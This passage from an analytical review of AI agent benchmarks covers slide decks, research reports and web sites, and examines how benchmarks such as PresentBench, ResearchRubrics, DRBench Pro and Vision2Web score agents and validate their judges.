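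This is because each person's ranking reflects both tastes that most people share and quirks of their own. Two people's rankings differ because of both sets of quirks, whereas a judge that tracked only the shared tastes would differ from a person only because of that person's quirks. If people's quirks are independent and equally large, such a judge's correlation with one person could reach about the square root of the correlation between two people, or √0.664 ≈ 0.81. This is only an approximation for rankings of five decks, and it assumes that 0.664 compares one individual with another. The paper doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

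A bigger problem is that people spent only about three minutes ranking each set of five decks, which is too little time to check them against 34 pages of source material. Their rankings correlate at 0.629 with scores for fundamentals and visual design alone, but at only 0.319 with scores for the three content dimensions alone. (The paper appears to swap the labels for these two rows, but the ticks beside them show which dimensions each includes.) Chen and colleagues conclude that people relied on what they could see quickly, such as structure and layout.

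That's plausible, but another possible explanation is that the judge's fidelity verdicts are unreliable, in which case removing them would also improve the correlation. The study can't distinguish between the two. Unlike DV-World's team, Chen and colleagues report no item-by-item comparison between their judge and people. Asking people to check a few hundred slides against the sources would help show which explanation is right.

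Until somebody does that, human rankings are good evidence of how well PresentBench assesses appearance and structure, but poor evidence of how well it assesses truth. Deleting the fidelity questions would bring the benchmark closer to people's rankings, but agents could then invent supporting details with little penalty, so Chen and colleagues were right to keep them.

Because people disagree this much, small differences in the total score are also less meaningful. Tiangong leads Zhipu by 1.1 points, which gives little reason to expect that most people would prefer Tiangong's deck for any given request.

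### One evaluator, three agreement figures

*PPTAgent* (Zheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an evaluator called PPTEval, which is different from the later benchmark PPT-Eval. It uses a model judge, originally GPT-4o, to mark the content and design of each slide and the coherence of the whole deck, each from 1 to 5.

The same criteria apply to every deck. The content criteria require concise, grammatical text with relevant images but don't require the text to agree with the source, so a well-written slide with a false figure could get full marks.

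Zheng and colleagues found that the evaluator agreed well with people, but two later teams got much lower figures.

| Study | Evaluator's ρ with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| PPTAgent | 0.74 | κ = 0.59 |
| SlidesGen-Bench | 0.53 | ρ = 0.85 |
| PresentBench | 0.303 | ρ = 0.664 |

The studies collected human ratings in different ways. In PPTAgent, four graduate students scored 250 decks, then discussed their scores and agreed on a consensus, which is more consistent than one person's opinion. The decks ranged from real presentations to the output of a simpler baseline system, and such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Raters in SlidesGen-Bench judged only how the slides looked, while those in PresentBench ranked overall quality, which gives raters more to disagree about.

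So none of these figures is the evaluator's true level of agreement with people. Similarly, the judge in Narayanan's study matched one panel of raters but not another. PresentBench and SlidesGen-Bench each found that its own method agreed most closely with people. Both results may well be right, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

*SlideLab* (2026), a paper on a slide-making agent, ran three scoring methods on the same decks, made from 100 scientific papers. PresentBench's checks and SlidesGen-Bench's quiz ranked the five systems identically except for the top two, which swapped places (ρ = 0.9). *SlideLab*'s own agent came first on the quiz and second on PresentBench. PPTAgent's evaluator had the same two systems on top. Methods that disagree about individual decks can evidently agree much better about systems averaged over many decks.

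### Quizzes, contrast and editability

In *SlidesGen-Bench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to rely less on a judge's overall opinion. They measured content, appearance and editability separately, on 189 tasks that come with source documents.

For content, a model writes ten multiple-choice questions about each source document, and another model answers them from the finished slides. This directly tests whether the slides preserve information from the document, but it does not penalise false claims that no question covers. The prompt also allows the answering model to make its "best inference" when the slides lack the answer, so some correct answers may come from its training data. This is more likely because many of the documents come from Wikipedia.

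For appearance, code calculates four properties: colour harmony, colourfulness, the contrast of text with its background, and how visual clutter varies from slide to slide. The contrast score is:

score = ln(c) / ln(21)

where c is the contrast ratio. Black text on white has a ratio of 21 and scores 1. Pale yellow text on white, with a ratio of about 1.05, scores 0.02, so this check catches the unreadable labels that passed the simple code checks on the sales chart.

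Yang and colleagues tuned some of the settings on 50 pairs of decks that people had ranked. The combined measure correlated with people's rankings at 0.71, against 0.57 for a model judge that scored similar qualities. Contrast alone reached 0.574 and colourfulness 0.224. Agreement between people was 0.85, so the measure misses a fair amount of what makes slides attractive. However, a deck always gets the same score, and that score doesn't depend on the choice of judge model.

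Editability is the most useful addition, because a deck often changes after the first draft. Yang and colleagues define six levels:

- **Level 0:** the slides are flat images.
- **Level 1:** some text is editable, but it may be broken into fragments.
- **Level 2:** text and graphics are separate, scalable objects.
- **Level 3:** related objects are grouped, and a master slide controls the layout.
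- **Level 4:** charts are linked to editable data.
- **Level 5:** animations and embedded media work.

Grading stops at the first level a deck fails. This makes sense up to level 4, which resembles DV-World's requirement for native charts. Level 5 is more doubtful, since many good decks have no animation.

The three measures favour different products:

| System | Quiz accuracy (%) | Appearance score | Editability level |
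|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 88.3 | 22.1 | 2 |
| Skywork-Banana | 83.8 | 27.3 | 1 |
| Quark | 81.4 | 16.9 | 3 |
| NotebookLM | 74.2 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Gamma | 70.3 | 17.1 | 2 |

Skywork-Banana, which generates slides as images, had the best appearance score of the nine systems tested. Quark had the worst, but its files were the easiest to edit. NotebookLM, which ranked first on PresentBench, came eighth on the quiz and last on editability. No system reached level 4.

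PresentBench could not have detected the editability problem, because it converts PowerPoint files to PDF before judging them.

### Changing an existing deck

*DECKBench* (Jang, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) tests revision directly. It starts with pairs of academic papers and slide decks and adds simulated editing instructions. An agent makes a deck and then revises it over several turns. Scoring covers fidelity, coherence, layout and how well the agent followed the instructions. This is closer to how people work than a single 2,300-token request, though the simulated instructions may be clearer and more consistent than a real colleague's.

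*PPT-Eval* (2026) has 120 tasks on 12 PowerPoint files, which agents carry out by clicking and typing in the program. Its rubrics give partial credit for intermediate steps and deduct points for unnecessary changes and poor appearance. The best agents had a success rate of 45%, compared with 80% for people. Partial credit is easier to defend for formatting than for factual claims. The deductions matter just as much, because an agent that fixes a title but also moves a chart without reporting it may create more work than it saves.

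In *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) estimate that the median *PPT-Eval* task affects one slide. Their benchmark, DeckEdit-Bench, has 183 tasks that affect an average of 9.4 slides each. For each task, they label every object on the affected slides as one that must change, may change or must stay the same. If the task is to change the font of all body text, for example, a footnote may change, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as body text.

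With these labels, ordinary code can grade 157 of the tasks without a model judge. An agent passes only if it makes every required change and no forbidden ones. Kim and colleagues tested their own editing agent with five models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and it passed 66.7% to 74.9% of the tasks, depending on the model.

Such strict checks are possible because an edit has a known starting point, so code can detect exactly what the agent changed. They still don't measure taste: if the request is to give every box a different colour, code can confirm that the colours differ, but it would accept an ugly palette.

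## ResearchRubrics and DRBench Pro: research reports

A research report starts from only a question, unlike an edit to a slide deck. Deep research agents, such as those sold by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, search the web and write a long report with citations. (OpenSkillEval also includes reports written from data tables.) ResearchRubrics and DRBench Pro mostly grade what a report says rather than whether its sources support it.

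### Requests and criteria in ResearchRubrics

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present 101 requests and 2,593 criteria for grading the answers. They adapted the requests from ideas in user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The median request is 68 words long, much closer to what people type than PresentBench's average of 2,300 tokens.

One person drafted each request with its criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. No language model wrote any of the criteria. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. The paper calls the writers experts, by which it means people with a strong science or technology background who are skilled at designing tasks. They chose subjects they were familiar with, but a historian might have written different criteria for the requests about history, which are among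 the most common.

Some criteria cover explicit requirements. If the user asks for a comparison of two products and a recommendation, the report must clearly recommend one. Other criteria cover implicit requirements, which a well-informed reader would expect without asking. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects. The remaining criteria cover synthesis, references, communication and following instructions.

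Implicit requirements can cover what a request leaves out, such as whether a sales chart for the board is accurate. But they also give the rubric writers more influence over the score, because informed readers can reasonably expect different things.

### Weights and partial credit

Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Negative weights are for errors, so a report loses points if it "meets" one of those criteria. The score is:

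score = Σ(weight × verdict) / Σ(positive weights)

In three-way grading, the verdict is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Binary grading counts "partly" as 0. Here is an invented example, for a request to compare two heat pumps and recommend one:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one of the two | 5 | Met |
| Compares running costs | 3 | Partly met |
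| Mentions noise | 2 | Not met |
| Misstates who can get a subsidy | −4 | Partly met |

Three-way grading gives (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 2) / 10, or 45%, and binary grading gives 5 / 10, or 50%. Binary grading is more lenient about errors because it deducts nothing for a partial error, although Sharma and colleagues describe it as a measure of strict compliance.

Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and a report that misses one is "fundamentally flawed". But high marks on other criteria can make up for the miss, as with DV-World's averages. The paper acknowledges that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish. Someone who has to rely on a report would learn more from the share of reports that met every mandatory criterion.

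### Results for three agents

| Agent | Three-way (%) | Binary (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7 | 61.5 | 7,519 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4 | 59.7 | 6,270 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6 | 48.7 | 1,829 |

These are the 2025 versions of the products. Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. A common type of criterion contributes more failures even if agents meet it as often as any other, so these two types aren't necessarily the hardest.

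Longer reports tended to score slightly higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI. A longer report has more chances to mention what the criteria require, and only the negative criteria discourage padding. Perplexity's reports were about a quarter as long as Gemini's, which some readers would prefer.

### Three judges and nine experts

Nine experts graded the 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With binary grading, macro-F1 was between 0.717 and 0.760, depending on the judge and the agent, which was at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. With three-way grading, macro-F1 was between 0.527 and 0.567.

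Macro-F1 was about 19 points lower on average with three verdicts than with two, and the paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. But much of the drop may be due to the extra verdict itself, because macro-F1 is naturally lower when there are more verdicts. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, a drop of 17 points.

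Sharma and colleagues also tried changing the criteria. Adding short examples, such as the name of a relevant study, raised binary agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement fell by about 20 points, almost to the level of guessing. The experts probably used the original wording. If so, the judges were answering different questions from the experts, and the drop shows that rewriting changed what the criteria meant. That is a good reason to rewrite criteria carefully, but it isn't evidence that models can't write useful ones from scratch.

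### DRBench Pro: criteria from Wikipedia

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia and a language model instead of human authors. The process starts with an article such as "Roguelike", about a genre of dungeon-exploring video games. Claude Opus 4.8 selects 50 articles linked from the starting article, then up to five linked from each of those 50, then up to five linked from each article added in the second step. This produces a tree of about 1,500 articles.

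The model then picks ten branches that fit together from the 50 and writes a request about their broader themes. It also writes one criterion for every link in those branches, an average of 306 per request. The agent receives only the request. The benchmark has 144 requests in 24 subject areas, with 44,102 criteria in total.

The roguelike request asks how the genre began and how early hardware, tabletop games and key people shaped it. One chain of criteria goes like this:

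1. The 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name.
2. In *Rogue*, death is permanent.
3. Players can avoid permanent death by restoring saved files, a form of cheating called "save scumming".

This method makes it easy to produce very detailed criteria, but many of them may not matter to the person asking for the report. About 80% of the criteria are three links away from the starting article. One criterion gives credit for explaining how seed values can generate very large game worlds. Huang and colleagues call this "an optional technical extension", but a report that leaves it out still loses credit.

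Human reviewers rated all 144 requests as worth researching and answerable from public sources. This is useful, but evidence that someone had wanted the answers would be stronger.

### Breadth, depth and overall coverage

DRBench Pro reports three scores. Breadth measures how many of the ten branches a report covers and how fully, depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts, and overall coverage combines the two.

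For each criterion, let x be 1 if the report meets it and 0 if it doesn't or only partly does. At the end of a chain, breadth and depth both equal x. Further up, the formulas are:

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the next criteria)

depth = 0.25x + 0.75 × d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

Here d is a weighted average of the depth of the next criteria, in which the deepest counts twice as much as the second deepest, and so on. The breadth of the whole report is a plain average over the ten branches. Its depth uses the same declining weights as d, so the best branch supplies half of the total weight. Finally:

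overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

For a branch containing only the three criteria about *Rogue*, the scores would be:

| Criteria met | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First and second | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| First and third | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Third only | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| First only | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Huang and colleagues intend the depth score to reward continuous chains, and skipping the second criterion does lower it, but reaching the end of the chain matters more. For example, a report that mentions only save scumming scores higher on depth than one that mentions only *Rogue*, the game that defined the genre.

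Separate scores for breadth and depth are still informative. On a request about the British media executive Lew Grade, Perplexity and Grok 4.5 had similar overall scores, 38.83% and 40.31%. Perplexity scored 27.33% for breadth and 55.19% for depth, while Grok's scores were almost exactly the reverse. A reader who wanted an introduction to Grade's career would probably prefer Grok's report.

None of the three scores penalises false statements. A report could satisfy every criterion, add several inventions and still get 100%.

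### Results for 16 agents

Huang and colleagues tested 16 agents, including these seven:

| Agent | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 57.04 |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 50.98 |
| o3 Deep Research (OpenAI) | 45.77 | 54.32 | 49.45 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, DRBench Pro's harness | 46.62 | 50.37 | 47.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.13 | 53.96 | 47.80 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.00 | 54.08 | 46.06 |
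| Qwen3.8 Max, its own web search | 31.08 | 44.09 | 36.53 |

OpenAI's product was ahead of Perplexity's, as it was on ResearchRubrics, but by a smaller margin.

Qwen3.8 Max's scores with two different harnesses differed by more than 11 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to different patterns of exploration. But DRBench Pro's harness searches only a saved copy of Wikipedia, which is also the source of the criteria. An agent searching the open web may find equally good material that matches fewer of those criteria.

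More searching can also raise scores a lot. On 24 of the requests, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.43% in DRBench Pro's harness and 57.11% in LangChain's Open Deep Research, an open-source harness. In LangChain's harness, it made 134 successful searches per request instead of 10 and wrote reports five times as long.

Report length doesn't fully explain the differences in scores, though. When the team asked seven models for 1,200-word reports on 24 requests, Qwen3.8 Max's score fell from 49.11% to 43.31%. Its reports were still more than five points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, despite being slightly shorter.

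Claude Opus 5 may also have benefited because an earlier Claude model built the tasks. The team rebuilt ten of them with another model, Kimi K2.6. Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, which is too small to be confident about with only ten tasks.

### DRBench Pro's two validations

For the first validation, three experts read 72 reports that six agents had written for 12 requests. They rated each report from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality. Huang and colleagues then compared the average ratings with DRBench Pro's scores for each request.

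| Score | Spearman's ρ with experts |
|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 0.833 |
| Breadth | 0.777 |
| Depth | 0.813 |
| Plain share of criteria met, against overall quality | 0.597 |

With six reports, ρ would be 0.83 if the first swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth. This is good agreement, and much better than counting the criteria met achieves. The complicated formulas therefore seem worthwhile, despite their odd treatment of some chains.

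It's a little surprising that coverage tracks overall quality so closely, since quality should also depend on accuracy and clarity. The same people gave all three ratings, so their opinions on breadth and depth may have influenced their overall ratings. The sample is also only 12 requests.

The second validation tests the judge using 3,695 single-criterion verdicts on 12 reports. With binary grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.893, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.865 and Qwen3.8 Max 0.840.

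Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no higher than 0.760 on ResearchRubrics. The criteria probably account for much of the difference, because it's easier to decide whether a report says that *Rogue* has permanent death than whether it draws its evidence together well. The labelling method may matter too. Huang and colleagues describe the labels as "human-reviewed", and if the reviewers were correcting existing verdicts, they may have agreed with those verdicts more often than if they had judged the reports from scratch.

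### Checking a claim against its source

Neither validation shows whether the reports' citations are good. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks this directly. Specialists adapted its 50 tasks from difficult exam questions in 13 fields. A model judge grades the writing and reasoning, and a separate system checks the claims in five steps.

1. A model splits the report into individual claims.
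2. It sorts the claims into six types, A to F. Type A claims have their own citation. Types B and C have none but depend on a source cited elsewhere in the report. Types D to F include statements about the report's structure and claims with no identifiable source.
3. For types B and C, the model traces the claim back to the sentences it depends on and borrows their citations.
4. The system opens the cited pages, and a model decides whether they support the claim.
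5. The system combines the verdicts into scores for the integrity and sufficiency of the evidence.

Han and colleagues give an example about solar panels:

| Claim | Type | Source to check |
|---|---|---|
| Some solar cells exceed 45% efficiency in laboratories [1] | A | 1 |
| The increase comes from layering different semiconductors | B | 1, from the previous sentence |
| Solar farms will therefore need less land | C | 1, from the previous paragraph |
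| The panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane | F | None |

A checker that looked only at cited sentences would test only the first claim. Tracing adds the second and third. The third claim fails if source 1 discusses efficiency but not land. The hurricane claim is the least supported of the four, but it is not tested for support. DEER's separate measure of evidence coverage may still penalise it.

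Each step can introduce errors. With Han and colleagues' settings, the first step found 90.7% of the claims that experts had identified. F1 was 79.0% for separating checkable claims from the rest and 87.3% for deciding whether a source supported a claim. This is accurate enough to compare agents over many reports, but checking whether a specific citation is sound still requires opening it.

Support is also different from truth. A report can cite a page accurately when the page itself is wrong.

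### Good reports with bad citations

In ResearchRubrics, the judge receives the request, the report and one criterion, but not the sources, so it can check that a citation is present but not whether the cited page says what the report claims. The paper separately counts 111 citations for Gemini, 81% of them accurate, and 31 for Perplexity, 90% of them accurate. Gemini had the higher score even though it had about 21 faulty citations and Perplexity had about three.

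DRBench Pro gives even less weight to sources. For the roguelike request, o3 Deep Research met 10 of the 12 criteria that Huang and colleagues published as examples. Its report has 31 numbered references, but they lead to only three articles. A reader might mistake the report for a broad survey of the evidence, and the score does not reflect how few sources it cites.

DEER's results show the same separation between content and sourcing, on a scale of 1 to 10:

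| System | Meets the request | Sound analysis | Evidence integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no web search | 5.54 | 6.21 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2, with web search | 5.50 | 6.05 | 5.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.92 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.79 | 5.33 | 6.97 |

GPT-5.2 without web search had the best content scores of all the systems tested and one of the worst scores for evidence. It could write a well-argued report from memory but couldn't look up sources to support it.

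*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the agent DualGraph, reports scores on DeepResearch Bench. This earlier benchmark measures report quality and citation accuracy separately. OpenAI Deep Research and Kimi's research agent had almost the same quality scores, 46.68 and 46.50, but their citation accuracy was 73.18% and 20.80% respectively.

DualGraph itself, running on GPT-5, had the highest quality score, 53.08, with a citation accuracy of 57.55%. Shi and colleagues object that the benchmark checks each citation alone, so it marks a citation as wrong if a claim needs two sources together. If a report says that sales rose in France and Spain and cites one source for each country, for example, neither source supports the whole sentence. The objection is fair, but such claims would have to be common to account for so many failures, and a reader who opens one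 of those links will still find only part of the evidence.

### Criteria that models write and filter

Experts take a long time to write criteria, and DRBench Pro's automatic criteria depend on Wikipedia's links. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from the reports themselves. Its 104 questions came from users of a financial research service, and one asks whether a particular stock will rise or fall tomorrow. Of the benchmarks in this section, it has the best source of tasks, because real customers wanted the answers.

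Ten products answered each question. Language models read the reports and proposed 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro then applied these criteria, and two filters followed.

| Stage | Criteria left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by models | 14,450 |
| All three judges agree on all ten reports | 3,687 |
| At least one report passes and at least one fails | 2,600 |

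This leaves an average of 25 criteria per question, about the same as in ResearchRubrics. Kimi met 58.58% of them, Gemini 53.31%, ChatGPT 46.69% and Perplexity 22.23%.

Luan and colleagues say the criteria produce "clearly differentiated rankings", but some separation is guaranteed because the second filter selects criteria that separate the products. Removing the criteria on which all the products got the same verdict increased the gap between the best and worst from 25.63 points to 36.35, but didn't change the order of the products.

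A criterion can separate products without measuring quality. For example, "The report contains more than five tables" would probably pass both filters, because judges can agree on it and reports differ in how many tables they have. The second filter would also remove an essential criterion, such as "The report discusses the company the user asked about", if every product met it. It did remove 31 criteria that no product met, and these could include the most useful targets for improvement.

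The first filter is biased towards questions with obvious answers, so it is likely to remove more of the criteria about insight. One judge was least consistent on those when it marked the same reports three times. Because the criteria come from the reports, they may also leave out something important that all ten products missed but that an expert writing from knowledge of the subject could include.

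The ranking is stable. Luan and colleagues removed each judge in turn, and the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.988. When they chose criteria using only seven products and ranked all ten, the average correlation was 0.978. These tests make it unlikely that one judge or a few products determined the order, but they don't show that the ranking reflects report quality, because a ranking based on report length could be just as stable.

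Three financial analysts also marked a sample of 4,052 items. Their majority verdict matched the panel's 90.42% of the time (κ = 0.81). The paper highlights 98.67% agreement, but that figure covers only the 71% of items on which the analysts were unanimous and the models were too. As with DV-World's judge, both figures measure agreement on how to apply the criteria, not on whether the criteria were worth including. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that calling their criteria "gold" doesn't prove that each one is correct.

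A better test would be to have analysts rank whole reports without seeing the criteria, then compare their ranking with the scores. DRBench Pro's first validation did something similar, and so did DEER. Two specialists rated each of 45 DEER reports, and five model judges graded the same reports with increasing amounts of help:

| What the judge had | Average ρ with specialists |
|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.59 |
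| Broad headings such as structure and analysis | 0.62 |
| 101 detailed criteria, the same for every task | 0.59 |
| Those criteria plus specialists' notes on the task | 0.71 |

Agreement between the specialists was 0.74. The 101 criteria alone did no better than asking for an overall score, but results improved when subject experts wrote down what a good answer should contain. This supports paying experts to write at least part of a rubric, though a model might write equally good notes.

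### Endorsing a score and giving one

Shi and colleagues instead validated their judge by asking five people with research experience to review its grading of ten DeepResearch Bench reports. Each person saw the judge's score and reasoning for all 254 criteria and marked each one "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 cases, or 97.5%.

People are much more likely to accept a score than to arrive at the same one themselves. Someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may also find 7 or 8 reasonable, especially after reading an argument for it. The same person could endorse a judge that gives report A an 8 and report B a 6, and another that does the opposite, so both judges would look excellent even though they disagree about which report is better. The study does show that people rarely found the judge's assessments absurd.

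*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges against experts' scores and preferences. Its collection, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 examples, averaging about 9,250 tokens, from six datasets. One of these is DeepResearch Bench, the source of the reports that Shi and colleagues used.

On 200 Chinese reports from that benchmark, judges agreed with people about which of two reports was better an average of 54.8% of the time without a rubric and 70.8% with one. The DualGraph study used different judges, reports and measures, so the gap between 70.8% and 97.5% isn't an exact measure of the effect of endorsement. But the gap is large enough that the two kinds of validation shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

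Judges did worse on a new set of 640 reports that kept their tables, figures and layout. Average agreement was 41.8% without a rubric and 47.9% with one. These results are a little better than they look. Guessing would be right less than half the time, because a judge had to match ties exactly. Chen and colleagues also counted refusals and reports too long for the model as errors.

Length alone didn't explain the mistakes, and some judges were more accurate on longer pieces of creative writing. The order of the two texts also affected some judges' choices. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier choice 55.6% of the time.

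In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and had plenty of general background, but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. In another case, both the report and the judge confused two streaming technologies. The judge gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

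A reader who saw the first judge's score beside a list of everything the report covered might well have called the score reasonable. Researchers who validate a judge by asking people whether they agree with its scores could test for this by changing some of the scores first. If people accepted a 6 as readily as the original 9, their approval would be weak evidence that the judge was accurate.

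## Vision2Web and WebUIProof: web sites tested by agents that use them

Design2Code (2024), an early benchmark, gave models pictures of 484 web pages to reproduce in code and measured how closely the results resembled the originals. A booking page that matched its design exactly would therefore have received full marks even if clicking "Reserve" did nothing.

WebGen-Bench (2025) asked for whole sites and sent a testing agent to use them. It has 101 written requests and 647 tests. In its first results, the best agent, which ran the model DeepSeek-R1 in a harness called Bolt.diy, scored 27.8%. Later scores are much higher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *INFINITEWEB*, tested four harnesses, including their own, with GPT-5:

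| Harness | WebGen-Bench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Bolt.diy | 67.0 |
| Claude Code | 74.3 |
| Codex | 81.2 |
| InfiniteWeb | 85.6 |

The comparison with 2025 isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues also gave every agent a picture of a design to follow, which the original benchmark doesn't include. But the harness clearly matters. InfiniteWeb, which writes its own tests and revises the code until it passes them, scored 77.4% even with the older GPT-4.1.

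### Vision2Web's three levels

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by scoring both resemblance and function. It has 193 tasks at three levels.

| Level | Tasks | What the agent receives | What it has to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static page | 100 | Pictures of one page at desktop, tablet and phone sizes | A page that matches at each size |
| Interactive site | 66 | About six pictures and a description of how the pages connect | Several linked pages that respond to clicks |
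| Full-stack system | 27 | Eight or nine pictures and a requirements document | A complete site, including the server and database behind it |

The designs come from C4, a large public collection of web pages. Code removed pages that were malformed or too simple, leaving 63,515. A model then scored these for rich functions, clear organisation and visual coherence, which left 7,391, and people made the final choice. The designs are therefore real, but the filters favour attractive, well-organised sites, so the tasks differ from work on a cluttered old site.

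The requests are also more complete than those most clients would write. A full-stack task includes a picture of each main page and a requirements document of about 4,300 tokens, nearly twice the length of PresentBench's requests. As with the slide decks, this detail makes grading easier but leaves the agent fewer decisions.

### One test, from requirement to verdict

One of Vision2Web's full-stack tasks is to build a forum for Airbnb hosts where only logged-in users can write posts, and each post needs a title, topic, sub-topic and content. Experts drafted tests for requirements like these, Claude Code turned the drafts into detailed steps, and people reviewed the result.

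The testing agent, which runs on the model GLM-4.6V, receives a list of actions and the conditions to check. It looks at screenshots and can click, type, scroll, wait, refresh or go back. For the forum, it does the following:

1. It logs in by typing "12345678" as a phone number, then opens the page for new posts.
2. It enters the title "Test topic", chooses a topic and sub-topic, and checks that all three appear correctly.
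3. It clicks "Submit" without writing any content. The site must refuse the post and display an error message.
4. It writes some content and submits again. The site must open the new post with the right title and content.

If a check fails, either the site or the tester may be at fault:

| Step | Fault in the site | Fault in the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | The "Continue" button does nothing | It types the phone number into the search box |
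| Fill in the form | Choosing a topic erases the title | It clicks beside the topic menu and reports that the menu is broken |
| Submit without content | The site publishes an empty post | It overlooks a small error message |
| Submit with content | The new post has the wrong title | It checks the page before the page has finished loading |

A person can usually tell which one caused a failure by repeating the steps by hand. One fault can also cause several failures. If the site publishes the empty post at step 3, the form is gone by step 4, so that step fails too. To limit this, He and colleagues test unrelated features in separate sequences.

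Sometimes the site and the tester both work correctly but the test is wrong. Many good sites disable the "Submit" button until the user has filled in every field. Such a site would never accept an empty post, but it would fail step 3 because it displays no error message. A site that rejected "12345678" as too short for a phone number would wrongly fail step 1, unless the full requirements allow eight digits.

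The test can also be too lenient. It never reloads the page after step 4, so a site could pass without saving the post.

### Results by level

The functional score is the share of checks like these that a site passes. For the visual score, a model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, divides each page into blocks and rates how closely each matches the design. The table gives percentages for four models run in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

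| Model | Static, visual | Interactive, visual | Interactive, functional | Full-stack, visual | Full-stack, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 38.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 23.9 | 61.4 | 18.3 | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.4 | 59.0 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 29.7 | 40.7 | 11.7 | 22.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the four at copying a single page and the worst at building a full-stack system that worked. A benchmark like Design2Code, which measures only resemblance, would have ranked it first. GPT-5's interactive sites looked little like the designs but passed most of the functional checks.

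A third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's full-stack sites never started and so failed every check, while all of GPT-5's started. The harness made a big difference too. GPT-5's functional score on full-stack tasks was 23.4% in Claude Code, less than half its score in OpenHands.

Among the sites that ran, features that depend on stored information were the hardest. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 66.3% of the checks on navigation but 43.6% of those on creating, changing and deleting records.

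These are models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later scored 48.6% for full-stack function, about twice as much as Sonnet 4.5.

When He and colleagues had four judges mark the work of four newer models, all four judges produced the same ranking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last even when it was the judge. This makes it less likely that Gemini came first on static pages because Gemini was also the benchmark's judge. On individual pages, the benchmark judge's rankings matched people's less closely than people's matched each other's, with an average ρ of 0.66 compared with 0.78.

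### What an 87% accurate tester does to the scores

People rechecked 250 of the testing agent's verdicts and found 218 of them, or 87.2%, correct. He and colleagues don't say how many of the 32 errors failed a working feature and how many passed a broken one. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, and p is the share of checks that a site really passes, then:

measured score = 0.872p + 0.128(1 − p) = 0.128 + 0.744p

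A perfect site would therefore score about 87%, and a real difference of 10 points between two agents would shrink to 7.4. The errors mostly cancel out for scores near 50%, so they have little effect on Claude Opus 4.5's 57.6%, but they matter more as sites improve. If WebGen-Bench's tester is about as accurate, InfiniteWeb's 85.6% may be close to the highest achievable score.

When GPT-5 mini replaced GLM-4.6V as the tester, the average functional score of three newer models rose only from 31.4% to 31.7%. The results are therefore less likely to reflect the quirks of one tester, though the two testers could still have disagreed on individual checks.

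### WebUIProof: tests derived from pages

Writing tests by hand takes a lot of expert time. Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, automated most of the work and produced about 3,000 tests for 219 tasks. They started from finished pages and worked backwards:

1. An agent studies a page's screenshots and code, describes the page and suggests some tests.
2. It uses the page, notes any menus and panels that open, and adds tests for them.
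3. It writes more tests for any listed element that has none, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates.

The description and the list of elements become the specification that models have to follow.

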